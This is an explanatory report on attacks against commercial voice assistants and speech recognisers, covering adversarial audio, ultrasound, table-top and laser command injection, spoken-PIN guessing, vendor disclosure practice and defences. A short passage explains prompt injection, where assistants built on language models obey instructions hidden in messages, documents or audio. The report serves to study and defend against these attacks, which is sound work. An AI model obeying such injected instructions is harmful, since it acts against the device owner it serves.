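# Security flaws in commercial voice assistants and speech-recognition services, and how vendors handle reports of them

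## How a voice product works and how a flaw in it is reported

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests, such as answering questions, playing music and sending messages. In many homes it also controls the lamps, the thermostat and the lock on the front door. The most widely used assistants are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, which Google is now replacing with its language model Gemini. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, there are more than 600 million Alexa devices. Assistants usually process speech with a speech recogniser, a model that turns sound into text. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell speech recognition on its own, as an online service that transcribes recordings customers send in.

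A security flaw in a voice product lets an outsider make it do something its owner never asked for. Some of these flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, of the kind found in any networked software. Others arise because the product takes commands by voice. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues described voice as a broadcast channel, open to anyone who can make a sound near the device, and showed that phones would act on commands most listeners could not understand. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and publish later. The vendor may fix the product, pay the researchers, or reply that nothing is wrong with the product.

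### One command, step by step

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and a built-in assistant. When someone says "Alexa, turn off the lights", the microphones turn changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, which the speaker's circuits measure thousands of times a second. These measurements go to the wake-word detector, a small model that runs all the time on the device and checks for a single phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Until the detector finds this wake word, the assistant treats nothing as a command. The detector can mistake similar-sounding phrases for the wake word, as Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*.

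Once the detector fires, the speech recogniser takes over. Carlini and colleagues divide its work into four stages. It first filters out frequencies beyond the range of the human voice and stretches too quiet to be speech. It then cuts the rest into frames of about 20 milliseconds and computes a short list of features for each, roughly the dominant frequencies. A model trained in advance matches those features to text, and a final stage ranks the candidate texts using grammar and other clues. Newer recognisers merge some of these stages. The step from sound to features matters most for security, because the later stages use only these features, and two recordings that sound quite different to a person may have nearly the same ones.

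The assistant then interprets the transcript. In older assistants, another model sorts the sentence into one of a fixed set of request types, here "switch a device off", and identifies the device as "kitchen lights".

The assistant may next check whether the speaker has permission to make the request. It may use speaker recognition, which identifies who is speaking rather than what they said. In the scheme that Wang and colleagues describe, this happens before the assistant processes the command. Commercial products check some requests and accept others without a check. HomeView, the smart-home display that Apple put on sale in November 2026, recognises up to six voices and faces, and makes a user's private data available only when that user's iPhone is on the same home network. Anyone in the room can change the thermostat, according to KSL's *Apple's HomeView brings personalized Siri to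 smart home*. Anyone can presumably control the lights too, since guests need to use them. Locks are a harder case. Apple's new speaker, the HomePod mini 2, also recognises up to six voices, and ETV Bharat's *Apple Launches HomeView Smart Display And HomePod mini 2* (2026) lists locking doors among the things people can do with it by voice.

Finally, the vendor's servers or the speaker itself sends an instruction to the lamp, often through the lamp maker's own online service.

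In the classic design, the speaker handled only the microphone and the wake word, and the vendor's servers did the rest of the processing. Newer hardware does more of the processing on the device. AWS reports that the latest Echo speakers do advanced speech and audio processing on Amazon's own chips, though the program logic behind Alexa still runs in the cloud.

### What language models changed

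By late 2026 all three vendors were using a language model to interpret requests, at least for customers with a supported device in a supported country. Amazon's version, Alexa+, costs Prime members nothing extra (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). It reached Japan in early access on 29 October 2026 (Mynavi News, 2026, *生成AI搭載「Alexa+」が日本上陸*).

When Amazon introduced the product in 2025, it explained that a router picks a model for each request from a pool that includes Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. The model then calls the interfaces of outside services, several in a row if needed, and can navigate a company's website as a person would if the company offers no such interface. Amazon also conceded that language models can be unpredictable, which it considered tolerable in some chats but unacceptable when the model controls devices in a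 home. It addressed this by tying the model's replies to reliable data.

Google's version for the home is Gemini for Home. The first speaker Google built for it went on sale on 25 June 2026. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* describes a gradual, opt-in release, so the old Assistant and the new one are both in use. The Gadgeteer (2026) reported that a household that switches cannot switch back, and that the change covers every compatible device in the home.

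Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026, and a software update had brought it to the HomePod mini 2 by early December (Morgan, 2026, *Apple’s HomePod mini 2 now has Siri AI*). The models run partly on the user's device and partly on servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute (Apple, 2026). Accounts differ on where the models come from. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training, while The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* reports that Siri AI runs on a custom Gemini model of about 1.2 trillion parameters. If The Next Web is right, Siri may share some of Gemini's weaknesses.

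The wake word gives less protection against attackers in the new design than it did before. Google's new speaker keeps its microphone open briefly after each answer so that the user can ask a follow-up question (Chen and Alexander, 2026, *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini*). Alexa+ also takes follow-ups without a fresh wake word, according to Business Standard's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to India with Hindi support, free early access*. Google's speaker also accepts several commands in one sentence.

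The bigger change is what the assistant reads. Siri AI searches the user's messages and emails and can answer questions about what is on the screen. Alexa+ accepts documents by email. Much of this text comes from other people, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should summarise from instructions it should follow. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in text or audio that the model was meant to treat only as data.

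An audio-language model takes sound as direct input, without a separate transcription step. It receives tone of voice, background noise and music along with the words, and at that point there is no transcript for a filter to inspect. An attacker can use any sound that shifts the model's behaviour in the direction they want, rather than having to produce a particular false transcript. It is hard to tell from outside how far home speakers already work this way. An older announcement by Amazon describes a dedicated speech-recognition engine for Alexa, which suggests that transcription was still a separate step. Neither Apple's press release on Siri AI nor Google's post on its new speaker specifies whether the model receives sound or text.

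### Who attacks, and from where

Some attackers are close enough for the device to hear them, such as a visitor, a neighbour at an open window, or someone with a loudspeaker in a shared office. Distance limits these attackers. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the phones stopped recognising speech from more than 3.5 metres away.

An attacker who supplies media or messages can be on another continent. The attacker uploads a song or video, or sends a text or calendar invitation, and the victim's own equipment plays it or feeds it to the assistant. However, this gives the attacker poor control over timing. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who hides commands in music cannot predict when the victim will press play or whether a listening device will be close enough. Phone calls and online meetings solve the timing problem, but the line distorts the sound.

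An attacker on the network sends requests, rather than sound, to the speaker or the vendor's servers and looks for a place where the software accepts them without adequate checks.

| Step | Where it usually runs | What an attacker could control |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Device | Any signal that reaches the microphone, including some that people do not notice |
| Wake-word detector | Device | A recording or imitation of the wake word; the moments after an answer, when the device needs none |
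| Speech recogniser | Cloud, increasingly also the device | A recording whose fine detail changes the transcript |
| Interpretation | Mostly cloud | The wording of the request; with a language model, also messages, web pages and documents |
| Permission check | Varies by product | A copy of an enrolled voice; the choice of a request that needs no check |
| Action | Cloud and home network | Requests that bypass speech and go straight to the device or the server |

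### Adversarial audio and how researchers measure it

Adversarial audio is a recording that someone has altered so that a speech recogniser transcribes something other than what a person hears. The original recording, such as a pop song, is the carrier. A person hears the song, but the recogniser outputs "turn off the lights".

How an attacker finds the right alteration depends on their access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and usually uses gradient descent. The attacker calculates how a tiny change at each point of the recording would move the model's output towards the desired text, makes the most useful changes, and repeats this many times while keeping the total alteration below a limit.

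In a black-box attack, such as one on Siri or Alexa, the attacker cannot access the model's parameters but can submit recordings and observe the output. Estimating the gradient this way takes a thousand queries or more, according to Wang and colleagues, and vendors tend to restrict heavy use by a single customer. The attacker can instead use a transfer attack, which means making the audio against an available model and hoping that it also works on the target. It sometimes does, because models trained for the same task on similar speech tend to have similar weaknesses.

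Much of the research does not test commercial products directly. Of the 30 attacks on speech recognisers that Wang and colleagues tabulate, 11 targeted DeepSpeech, a recogniser with freely available versions, or its successor. Only three relied on transfer. When the same researchers tried six prominent attack techniques on commercial assistants, the assistants resisted them better than the literature had led the researchers to expect, and white-box attacks transferred poorly. Sound played in a room loses energy and picks up echoes, which can ruin an alteration that worked when the audio was supplied as a file. These results date from 2023, so they offer little evidence about assistants built on language models.

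The success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted under stated conditions, which matter as much as the percentage. Carlini and colleagues garbled three commands by removing sound features that people use and recognisers do not, then played each one 40 times to phones in a conference room. The phones recognised 60% of the garbled commands, against 85% of the plain ones. Success varied widely by command. The garbled "OK Google" worked 38 times out of 40, and people transcribed it correctly only 22% of the time. The garbled "call 911" worked 16 times out of 40, and people transcribed it correctly 94% of the time, so it failed as a hidden command.

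The usual measure of how much an attacker has altered a recording is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (power of the original recording ÷ power of the alteration)

At 20 dB the logarithm equals 2, so the alteration has one hundredth of the recording's power. Its waves are about a tenth as high as the recording's, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude. At 10 dB the alteration would have a tenth of the recording's power, and at 30 dB a thousandth. A higher SNR means a smaller alteration, which usually makes the attack harder.

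The SNR is averaged over a whole recording, so it is a rough guide to what people notice. An alteration that is inaudible under a drum solo may be obvious in a pause, so some attackers place theirs close to frequencies that are already loud in the carrier. Papers also use SNR to mean something else. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, it is the level of the spoken command relative to the room's background noise (15 dB in the main test, from 88 dB against 73 dB), and a higher value helps the attacker.

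### What happens to a report

A researcher who has made such a song and can switch off strangers' lights with it would usually tell the vendor privately and delay publication so that the vendor can act first. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Ninety days is a common delay, though the parties can agree on another.

The report goes to the vendor's security team with a description, a recording and the steps for repeating the attack. Many reports get no further than the next step, triage, in which an analyst tries to reproduce the effect, checks whether somebody has reported it before, and decides whether it is a security matter.

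If the team accepts the report, it rates the flaw's severity, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the system. An analyst records from how far away the attack works, how difficult it is, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do something, and how badly the attack damages the secrecy, correctness or availability of data and systems. CVSS converts these answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical.

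The vendor then fixes the flaw, mitigates it or declines to act. A mitigation makes an attack harder or less harmful without removing its cause. Carlini and colleagues tested several mitigations, including a notice to the user whenever the phone accepts a voice command and a spoken challenge the user must answer. If the vendor runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports of flaws within a stated scope, the researcher may receive money at this point.

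A confirmed flaw can also get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label made up of the year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. The US non-profit MITRE runs the catalogue, and many large vendors, including Apple and Google, can assign identifiers for their own products. The entry names the product and usually the affected versions, so that administrators know what to update. Publication comes last, ideally after customers have received the fix.

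### Why a model's error fits badly

This procedure developed around software bugs. For example, a researcher notices that a program fails to check a password, and the programmer adds the check and releases a new version. A speech recogniser that transcribes a doctored song as a command may contain no such mistake, since every line of its code can be correct. The error lies in the millions or more parameters that training produced, and engineers cannot trace it to a particular one. Retraining the model on the researcher's recordings may stop those recordings from working, but others made by the same method may still work.

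Versions are also a problem, because the recogniser often runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor can replace it without telling anyone. Customers have nothing to install, so the version details in a CVE entry, the part most useful to them, are of little help. Researchers also have trouble telling why an attack stopped working. If the song stops working in March, the vendor may have repaired the flaw, or a routine update may have blocked the attack as a side effect. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakening of many published attacks to the continual improvement of commercial systems. Attacks can weaken in this way without anyone fixing the flaw in the sense that a CVE entry implies.

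The severity questions also fit voice attacks poorly. CVSS distinguishes attacks that come over a network, from an adjacent network, through local access or by physical contact. A command shouted across a room does not exactly match any of these. The nearest is probably "adjacent", which also covers Bluetooth, but the same command in an online video could reasonably be scored as "network", so two competent analysts could score one recording quite differently.

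All speech recognisers mishear, and ordinary mistakes, such as playing the wrong song, are not reported as security flaws. An error can reasonably be called a vulnerability if an outsider can cause it on purpose, fairly reliably, and with a result that harms the owner. Each of these conditions is a matter of degree. A vendor might not take an attack seriously if it works four times in ten on a lamp, but the same rate on a front-door lock would be hard to dismiss. The model's error is identical in both cases, but the damage depends on what the household has connected to the speaker and on which requests the assistant checks.

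## Ultrasound and laser commands to phones and smart speakers

An attacker can also control a voice assistant with signals that people cannot hear but microphones respond to, such as ultrasound (sound above about 20 kHz) and rapidly flickering laser light. The right signal can make a microphone produce nearly the same electrical output as spoken words would. The assistant's speech recogniser then transcribes the command correctly, although nobody in the room heard it. Retraining the recogniser would not obviously prevent this, and a recogniser that copes better with distorted speech might make the attack easier.

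Most of this research starts from ultrasound. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent inaudible commands to phones, tablets, computers, a smart speaker and a car, and nearly all of the devices responded to them.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

Phones and smart speakers use tiny microphones in which a thin membrane sits next to a fixed plate. Sound bends the membrane, which changes the electrical capacitance between the two, and a chip converts the change into a voltage. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range of human hearing. An ultrasound command still gets through to the recogniser because it has already shifted down to audible frequencies before it reaches the filter.

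The attacker starts with a recording of a command, m(t), and a steady ultrasonic tone. The pitch of that tone is the carrier frequency, f. The attacker makes the tone stronger and weaker in step with the recording, as an AM radio station does with a radio wave:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) × cos(2πft)

If the microphone's output were exactly proportional to s(t), the filter would remove all of it. Real microphones and amplifiers are slightly nonlinear, which means that they also add a small amount of the signal's square:

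output = A × s(t) + B × s(t)²

Here A and B depend on the device, and B is much smaller than A. Because cos²x = ½(1 + cos 2x), the squared part equals

s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² × cos(4πft)

The filter removes A × s(t), which lies around the frequency f, and the last term, which lies around 2f. This much gets through:

B × (½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²)

The ½ is a constant and makes no sound. The m(t) is the original command at its original pitch, and the ½m(t)² is distortion.

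Suppose the "command" is a plain 400 Hz tone and the carrier frequency is 30 kHz. The attacker's loudspeaker then emits three frequencies, 29.6, 30 and 30.4 kHz, and people can hear none of them. Squaring creates new tones at the differences between these frequencies, which are 0.4 and 0.8 kHz. If the attacker varies the carrier as strongly as possible, so that m(t) = cos(2π × 400t), the audible part of the output is

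B × cos(2π × 400t) + ¼B × cos(2π × 800t)

The microphone's output therefore contains the 400 Hz tone and an 800 Hz by-product with a quarter of its amplitude. If the attacker varies the carrier half as strongly, the by-product falls to an eighth of the wanted tone's amplitude, but the wanted tone is also half as strong. Speech consists of many tones at once, so it produces many such by-products.

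Zhang and colleagues made this measurement on a Nexus 7 tablet, also with a 400 Hz tone. They found the 800 Hz by-product and another at 1,200 Hz, which a purely squared term cannot create, and suspected that the tablet's audio circuits added further distortion. At carrier frequencies below 23 kHz, both by-products were stronger than the tone itself, and the tablet no longer recognised spoken commands. The best carrier frequency for this tablet was 24.1 kHz. The formula explains why the attack is possible, but an attacker still has to buy a device of the same model and measure which frequencies work.

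The researchers also compared recordings of the word "Hey" using the features that recognisers rely on. When a phone played the word aloud, the recording differed from the original by 3.1 on a standard distortion scale. When the word was sent by ultrasound, the difference was 7.6, only just within the range that recognisers can usually handle (below 8).

### What DolphinAttack achieved

The researchers ran the main experiments in a laboratory with about 55 dB of background noise. They used a signal generator and an ultrasonic loudspeaker that produced 125 dB at 10 cm. They counted an attempt as successful only if the device recognised every word. On each device, they woke the assistant by hand and then tested ordinary commands. If the assistant had a wake word, they also tried to wake it by ultrasound.

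| Device | Assistant | Maximum distance for a command | Maximum distance for the wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 | Google Now, an earlier Google assistant | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p | Microsoft's Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | Samsung's S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
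| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Nexus 5X | Google Now | 6 cm | 11 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | Failed | 2 cm |

The iPhones all ran Siri, but the distance from which they accepted commands ranged from 2 cm to 175 cm. Two iPhones of the same model gave similar results. This suggests that the variation comes from the microphone and its circuits, which differ between models, rather than from the recogniser. Software also made some difference. On one iPhone, Siri accepted commands from 30 cm away, while voice search in Google's Chrome browser accepted them from only 16 cm.

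Noise made long commands much less reliable. With simulated office noise of 55–65 dB, an Apple Watch recognised both "Hey Siri" and "turn on airplane mode" every time. With street noise of 75–85 dB, it recognised the wake word in 90% of attempts but the longer command in only 30%. Language made little difference to success rates, which averaged between 96% and 100% for three commands in English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish when the loudspeaker was 20 cm from the watch.

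The attack worked, but the equipment that produced these results would be hard to hide. The researchers also built a portable version around a smartphone. It worked from 2 cm away, or 27 cm with a small amplifier, so an attacker walking past would have to come very close. At carrier frequencies of 20 and 21 kHz, some of the signal also leaked into the audible range and sounded like crickets. The only car in the study, an Audi Q3, accepted commands at carrier frequencies from 21 to 23 kHz, where speech with a normal range of pitches would probably leak too.

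Song and Mittal at Princeton, working on the same idea at the same time, achieved a longer range. Their *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports that attacks succeeded in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Turning up the power does not extend the range much, because the attacker's loudspeaker is nonlinear too. At high power, the loudspeaker itself squares the signal, and people nearby begin to hear the command. A later team got around this by splitting the signal among 61 small loudspeakers, none of which played enough of it to be intelligible. This raised the range to 7.6 metres with 6 watts of power, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). The 61 loudspeakers are even harder to hide than one, and they need a clear path to the target.

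### Through the table top

Ultrasonic commands can also reach a phone through the table it is lying on. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) stuck a small disc to the underside of a table. The disc changes shape when it receives a voltage, which makes the table top vibrate at an ultrasonic frequency. The vibration spreads in all directions and passes through the body of the phone to the microphone, where the same nonlinearity recovers the command. The disc costs about five dollars and is hidden from the phone's owner, but the attacker needs access to the room beforehand.

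The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones, 11 with Google Assistant and four with Siri. The researchers blocked the microphone opening of a Xiaomi Mi 5 with cotton and tape to check that the vibration reached the microphone through the phone's body. Ultrasound sent through the air stopped working, but ultrasound sent through the table still did. Noise was less of a problem than in DolphinAttack because most of the energy stayed inside the table. At noise levels of 75–85 dB, a Google Pixel still recognised a command in 80% of attempts.

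The attack's success depended heavily on the table's material. At 1.5 watts, it worked every time along the full length of a 30-foot (about 9-metre) aluminium strip, but the strip was only six inches wide, and few people have such a table. On medium-density fibreboard, a cheap and common furniture material, the range was less than 50 cm. The attack failed on a plastic table, partly because plastic transmits little of the vibration to the phone.

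Two phones, the Huawei Mate 9 and the Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, resisted the attack. Both have curved backs. To test whether Samsung's software was responsible, the researchers installed the same alternative version of Android on the Note 10+ and on a Xiaomi phone that had been vulnerable. The attack still worked on the Xiaomi and still failed on the Samsung. The researchers concluded that the shape and materials of the Samsung's body were the likely reason, so the protection may have been accidental.

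SurfingAttack also let the attacker hear the assistant's answers. The first silent command turned down the phone's volume, and a microphone under the table recorded what the assistant said. The researchers had a phone read out a one-time passcode from a text message. They also had it call a contact and talked to that person in an imitation of the owner's voice. In a quiet laboratory, the phone's replies at low volume faded into the background noise beyond about 50 cm. Five volunteers noticed nothing as long as they did not look at their screens. The group was small, but the experiment shows that an attacker can keep the assistant's replies from revealing a silent command.

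### A laser through the window

Light fades less quickly in air than ultrasound and passes through closed windows, which block much of the ultrasound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied the brightness of a laser in step with a recorded command and aimed it at the small opening above a device's microphone. The microphone responded to the changes in brightness as if they were changes in air pressure. The attack needs neither an ultrasonic carrier nor the squaring step because the microphone's output follows the brightness directly.

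To find the cause, the researchers opened a microphone and aimed a very narrow beam at its parts. The signal was strongest when the beam hit the chip that converts the membrane's movement into a voltage. Light creates small currents in a chip, and this chip passed them on as sound. When the researchers covered the chip with opaque resin, aiming the beam at it produced no signal. Aiming at the membrane still worked, probably because the light made it vibrate. In a normal attack, the light enters through the microphone's opening and reflects off the metal casing, so both effects probably contribute.

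The team tested 17 devices with four commands: asking the time, setting the volume to zero, buying an item and opening a garage door. A device counted as vulnerable at a given distance only if it recognised all four commands three times in a row. One of the two assistants on Facebook's Portal Mini never recognised the word "laser", so the researchers dropped the shopping command for that assistant. The US limit for consumer laser pointers is 5 milliwatts (mW), but some of the pointers the researchers bought were far more powerful than their labels stated.

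| Device | Minimum power at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Echo Plus, second generation | 2.9 mW | 50 m | At least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | Not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | Not tested | 10 m |
| Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | Not tested | 5 m |

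"At least" means that the corridor ended before the attack stopped working. For safety reasons, only the weaker laser could be used in the longer corridor. Devices stopped responding quite suddenly beyond their maximum range. The Google Home Mini made one error in 40 attempts at 20 metres and recognised nothing at 27 metres.

In a more realistic test, the researchers stood in a bell tower and aimed a 5 mW laser at a Google Home on a fourth-floor window sill 75 metres away. The attack worked through a closed double-glazed window in windy weather. The attacker needs a direct view of the microphone, steady equipment and a device that stays still, so a smart speaker near a window is a much easier target than a phone in someone's hand. The owner might notice a bright spot on the speaker. An infrared laser leaves no visible spot, but the researchers tried one only at 30 cm, because invisible beams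 are dangerous to the eyes.

Before publishing, Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, the lock maker August, the carmakers Ford and Tesla, and Analog Devices, a major supplier of microphones. They stayed in touch with these companies' security teams and with two US government bodies, the Food and Drug Administration and ICS-CERT, which dealt with the security of industrial control systems. All sides agreed to publication on 4 November 2019. The paper does not report what the companies replied or whether they changed anything. Several companies can be involved in the same attack, since a single command that opens a front door may depend on a microphone from one company, an assistant from another and a lock from a third.

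### Silent commands from the victim's own loudspeaker

DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and Light Commands all require the attacker to bring equipment to the victim. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested that an attacker could put silent commands into an online video instead. The victim's loudspeaker would have to play them, but most phones cannot play carrier frequencies above 24 kHz, and many of the devices tested in DolphinAttack responded best to higher frequencies.

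Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, lowered the signal's frequency instead of improving the loudspeaker. Their attack, NUIT, uses frequencies between 16 and 20 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can produce and many adults can barely hear. According to the researchers' website, *What is NUIT?*, the sound can attack an assistant on the device that plays it, such as a phone, or on another device nearby. Some smart speakers also carry out audible commands that they play themselves.

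The University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA), where two of the researchers worked, described some possible routes for the attack in a press release. A smart television could play a video whose soundtrack carries the signal to a phone on the sofa, or a participant in an online meeting could unmute and play the signal to a phone next to someone's computer. The sound has to be loud enough, and the command must be very short. UTSA's *Uncovering the unheard* (2023) gives the limit as "77 milliseconds (or 0.77 seconds)". The two figures differ by a factor of ten, and only the longer one leaves enough time for a spoken command.

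The researchers tested 17 devices. Siri required an imitation of the owner's voice, while the other assistants responded to any voice, including a robotic one. On an iPhone, the attacker could mute Siri's reply but not the video, because the phone controls the two volumes separately.

Some people can hear these frequencies. Zhang and colleagues avoided the range from 18 to 20 kHz because children can still hear it, and some of NUIT's frequencies are even lower. A family might notice a strange whistle during a video, though they would hardly recognise it as a command. An attacker would probably accept that risk to reach people over the internet.

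### Remedies in the microphone

The most direct remedy against ultrasound is a microphone that does not respond to it. An extra filter after the microphone would not help, because the audible copy of the command already exists at that point. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound and cite the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted nearly all of their attempts, as evidence that this is feasible. They also propose a circuit that detects a modulated ultrasonic signal, works out which command it contains, and subtracts that command before the filter. Normal speech would pass through unchanged because it has no matching ultrasonic copy.

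Neither measure would stop a laser. To do that, the manufacturer has to keep light away from the microphone's chip and membrane. Some microphone makers already cover the chip with opaque resin, but Sugawara and colleagues found this uncommon in smart speakers, and in their own test it left the membrane exposed. A small plate or shutter inside the microphone could block a straight beam while sound travels around it, but it would have to block infrared and ultraviolet light as well as visible light. Cloth gives only partial protection. The Google Home Mini, which has cloth over its microphones, needed 16 mW of laser power, compared with 0.5 mW for the Google Home, but an attacker could easily produce 16 mW. The researchers thought the thicker fabric of Apple's HomePod might be enough, but did not test it.

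NUIT is harder to design against because it partly overlaps with frequencies that microphones are supposed to record. A filter strict enough to remove all of it would also remove some of the treble from music and video recordings. A manufacturer could accept this loss more easily in a smart speaker, which mostly listens to speech, than in a phone.

### Remedies in software

Detecting attacks in software is attractive, even if the microphone remains vulnerable, because vendors can update devices that people already own. Zhang and colleagues found that demodulated speech differs from normal speech between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and they trained a simple classifier to recognise the differences. It sorted all 14 test recordings correctly, but all of them contained the same phrase, "Hey Siri", spoken by synthetic voices from two companies. The result is weak evidence that the method would work in a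 real home.

The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes two other detection methods. EarArray compares the signals at different microphones on the same device, since ultrasound fades faster than audible sound. A detector for SurfingAttack raises an alarm when the strength of high frequencies, which human speech hardly contains, exceeds a set threshold. Its inventors tested it on 54 attacks with different tables, distances and devices. Both methods have to avoid rejecting real customers, who may speak through a closed door or with a television in the background, and a vendor will be reluctant to install a detector that makes its assistant seem unresponsive.

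A device could also detect a narrow laser beam by comparing the signals from its microphones, because the beam hits only one of them while sound reaches them all. None of the devices tested in Light Commands appeared to make this comparison before obeying a command. An attacker could probably defeat a simple comparison with a wider beam. The researchers used a modified flashlight to light up an entire Google Home from 10 metres away.

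*SUAD* (2025) counters attacks through table tops by adding inaudible signals that disrupt the hidden command, and reports that these signals leave normal voice commands intact. This would protect a phone without changing its microphone, but something has to produce the blocking signal whenever the phone might be listening.

### Voice matching and PINs

A vendor that cannot keep a false command out can still try to limit what it achieves, for example by checking that the voice is the owner's, but synthetic voices have passed this check in tests. In DolphinAttack, 35 of 89 synthetic voices woke an iPhone that the researchers had trained on a different synthetic voice. Sugawara and colleagues trained four phones and tablets on a real woman's voice and tried the 18 English voices of an online speech service. On every device, at least one of these voices passed as the owner. They also found that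 Apple and Google checked only the wake word, so an attacker could speak the rest of the command in any voice. Speakers that accept follow-up questions without a wake word would presumably check the voice even less often.

Smart speakers were even more permissive. At the time of the laser tests, voice recognition was off by default on Alexa and Google speakers, and served mainly to personalise answers for different members of a household. When it was on, both refused purchases requested in an unknown voice but still unlocked doors. The researchers guessed that the speakers refused the purchases because they could not identify which account to charge.

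A spoken PIN should protect a door better if the attacker cannot overhear or guess it. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts and then required the user to open the phone app. Google left PIN checking to the makers of the connected products. August's smart lock accepted PINs as short as one digit and set no limit on wrong attempts. The researchers wrote a program that spoke one PIN after another, at about 13 seconds each, and would have needed 36 hours to try all 10,000 four-digit combinations. It opened the lock when it reached the right PIN. Ford also set no limit on PIN guesses for its remote commands to unlock doors and start the engine, although the engine stopped as soon as anyone shifted the car out of "Park".

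A PIN also protects only the commands that require one. August's lock required a PIN, but voice-controlled garage door openers often did not, and an open garage may be as useful to a burglar as an unlocked door.

These were the easiest problems in the attack to fix. A limit on wrong guesses needs no new microphone and probably no new lock, and it also helps against an intruder who shouts through the letterbox. Sugawara and colleagues suggest another easy fix, a simple random question that the user must answer before a sensitive command takes effect. An attacker behind a window cannot easily hear the question. It offers less protection against SurfingAttack, in which the attacker has a microphone under the table. Customers may also dislike having to answer a question each time they want to unlock the door.

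### Why vulnerable microphones stay in use

Chen, one of the NUIT researchers, said in UTSA's press release that the flaw lies in the microphone's design and that the manufacturer would have to address it. This is almost impossible for devices already in people's homes, because no update can add a light barrier or make an analogue part more linear. The vendor would have to open or replace millions of sealed devices, at a cost out of proportion to the harm demonstrated outside a laboratory. Companies recall products that catch fire, but owners would have little reason to return a device because its microphone responds to ultrasound, since it still works well for them.

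Responsibility is also hard to assign. The microphone maker supplies a part that records speech to specification. The assistant's vendor chooses the microphone, its housing and the checks made before a command is carried out, and the lock maker may choose the rules for PINs. Each can reasonably argue that another company is better placed to fix the problem. A CVE entry does not easily settle who is responsible, because the same microphone may be used in many products and may be vulnerable in one housing but safe in another.

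Vendors can therefore realistically only improve the next model and restrict what the old ones can do by voice. Owners can partly protect themselves by keeping speakers away from windows, which prevents most laser attacks, and by disabling the assistant on a phone's lock screen, which leaves an attacker much less to exploit. UTSA also recommends earphones, because their sound is too weak to reach the microphone.

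It is unclear how much newer products have improved. The phones and speakers in DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and Light Commands all date from before 2020, so the ranges measured on them are a poor guide to a speaker bought in 2026. The tests that Wang and colleagues ran on commercial assistants in 2023 focused on AI-driven audio attacks rather than ultrasound or lasers. *SUAD* still treated ultrasound through table tops as a working attack in 2025. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers can also carry hidden prompts to commercial and open-source language models that accept speech.

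## Alexa versus Alexa and the speaker that obeys its own loudspeaker

In April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second television advertisement aimed partly at the smart speakers in viewers' homes. An actor in the chain's uniform said he had too little time to list the ingredients of a Whopper, then asked, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" (Kell, 2017, *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*). Speakers and phones around the United States answered by reading from the burger's Wikipedia page. The advertisement needed no ultrasound, laser or altered recording, because the devices correctly recognized an ordinary wake word and question spoken on television.

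Burger King had not consulted Google, which blocked the trigger within a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Burger King Spams Google Home With New TV Commercial* (2017) reports that the block took less than three hours. People could still ask the same question themselves, so Google had probably blocked the sound of the advertisement rather than the words. Pranksters had meanwhile changed what some speakers said without access to the advertisement or to Google's systems. They edited the Wikipedia page, and the speakers listed toenail clippings and rat among the ingredients, according to PYMNTS's *Google Home Activated By Burger King Ad*.

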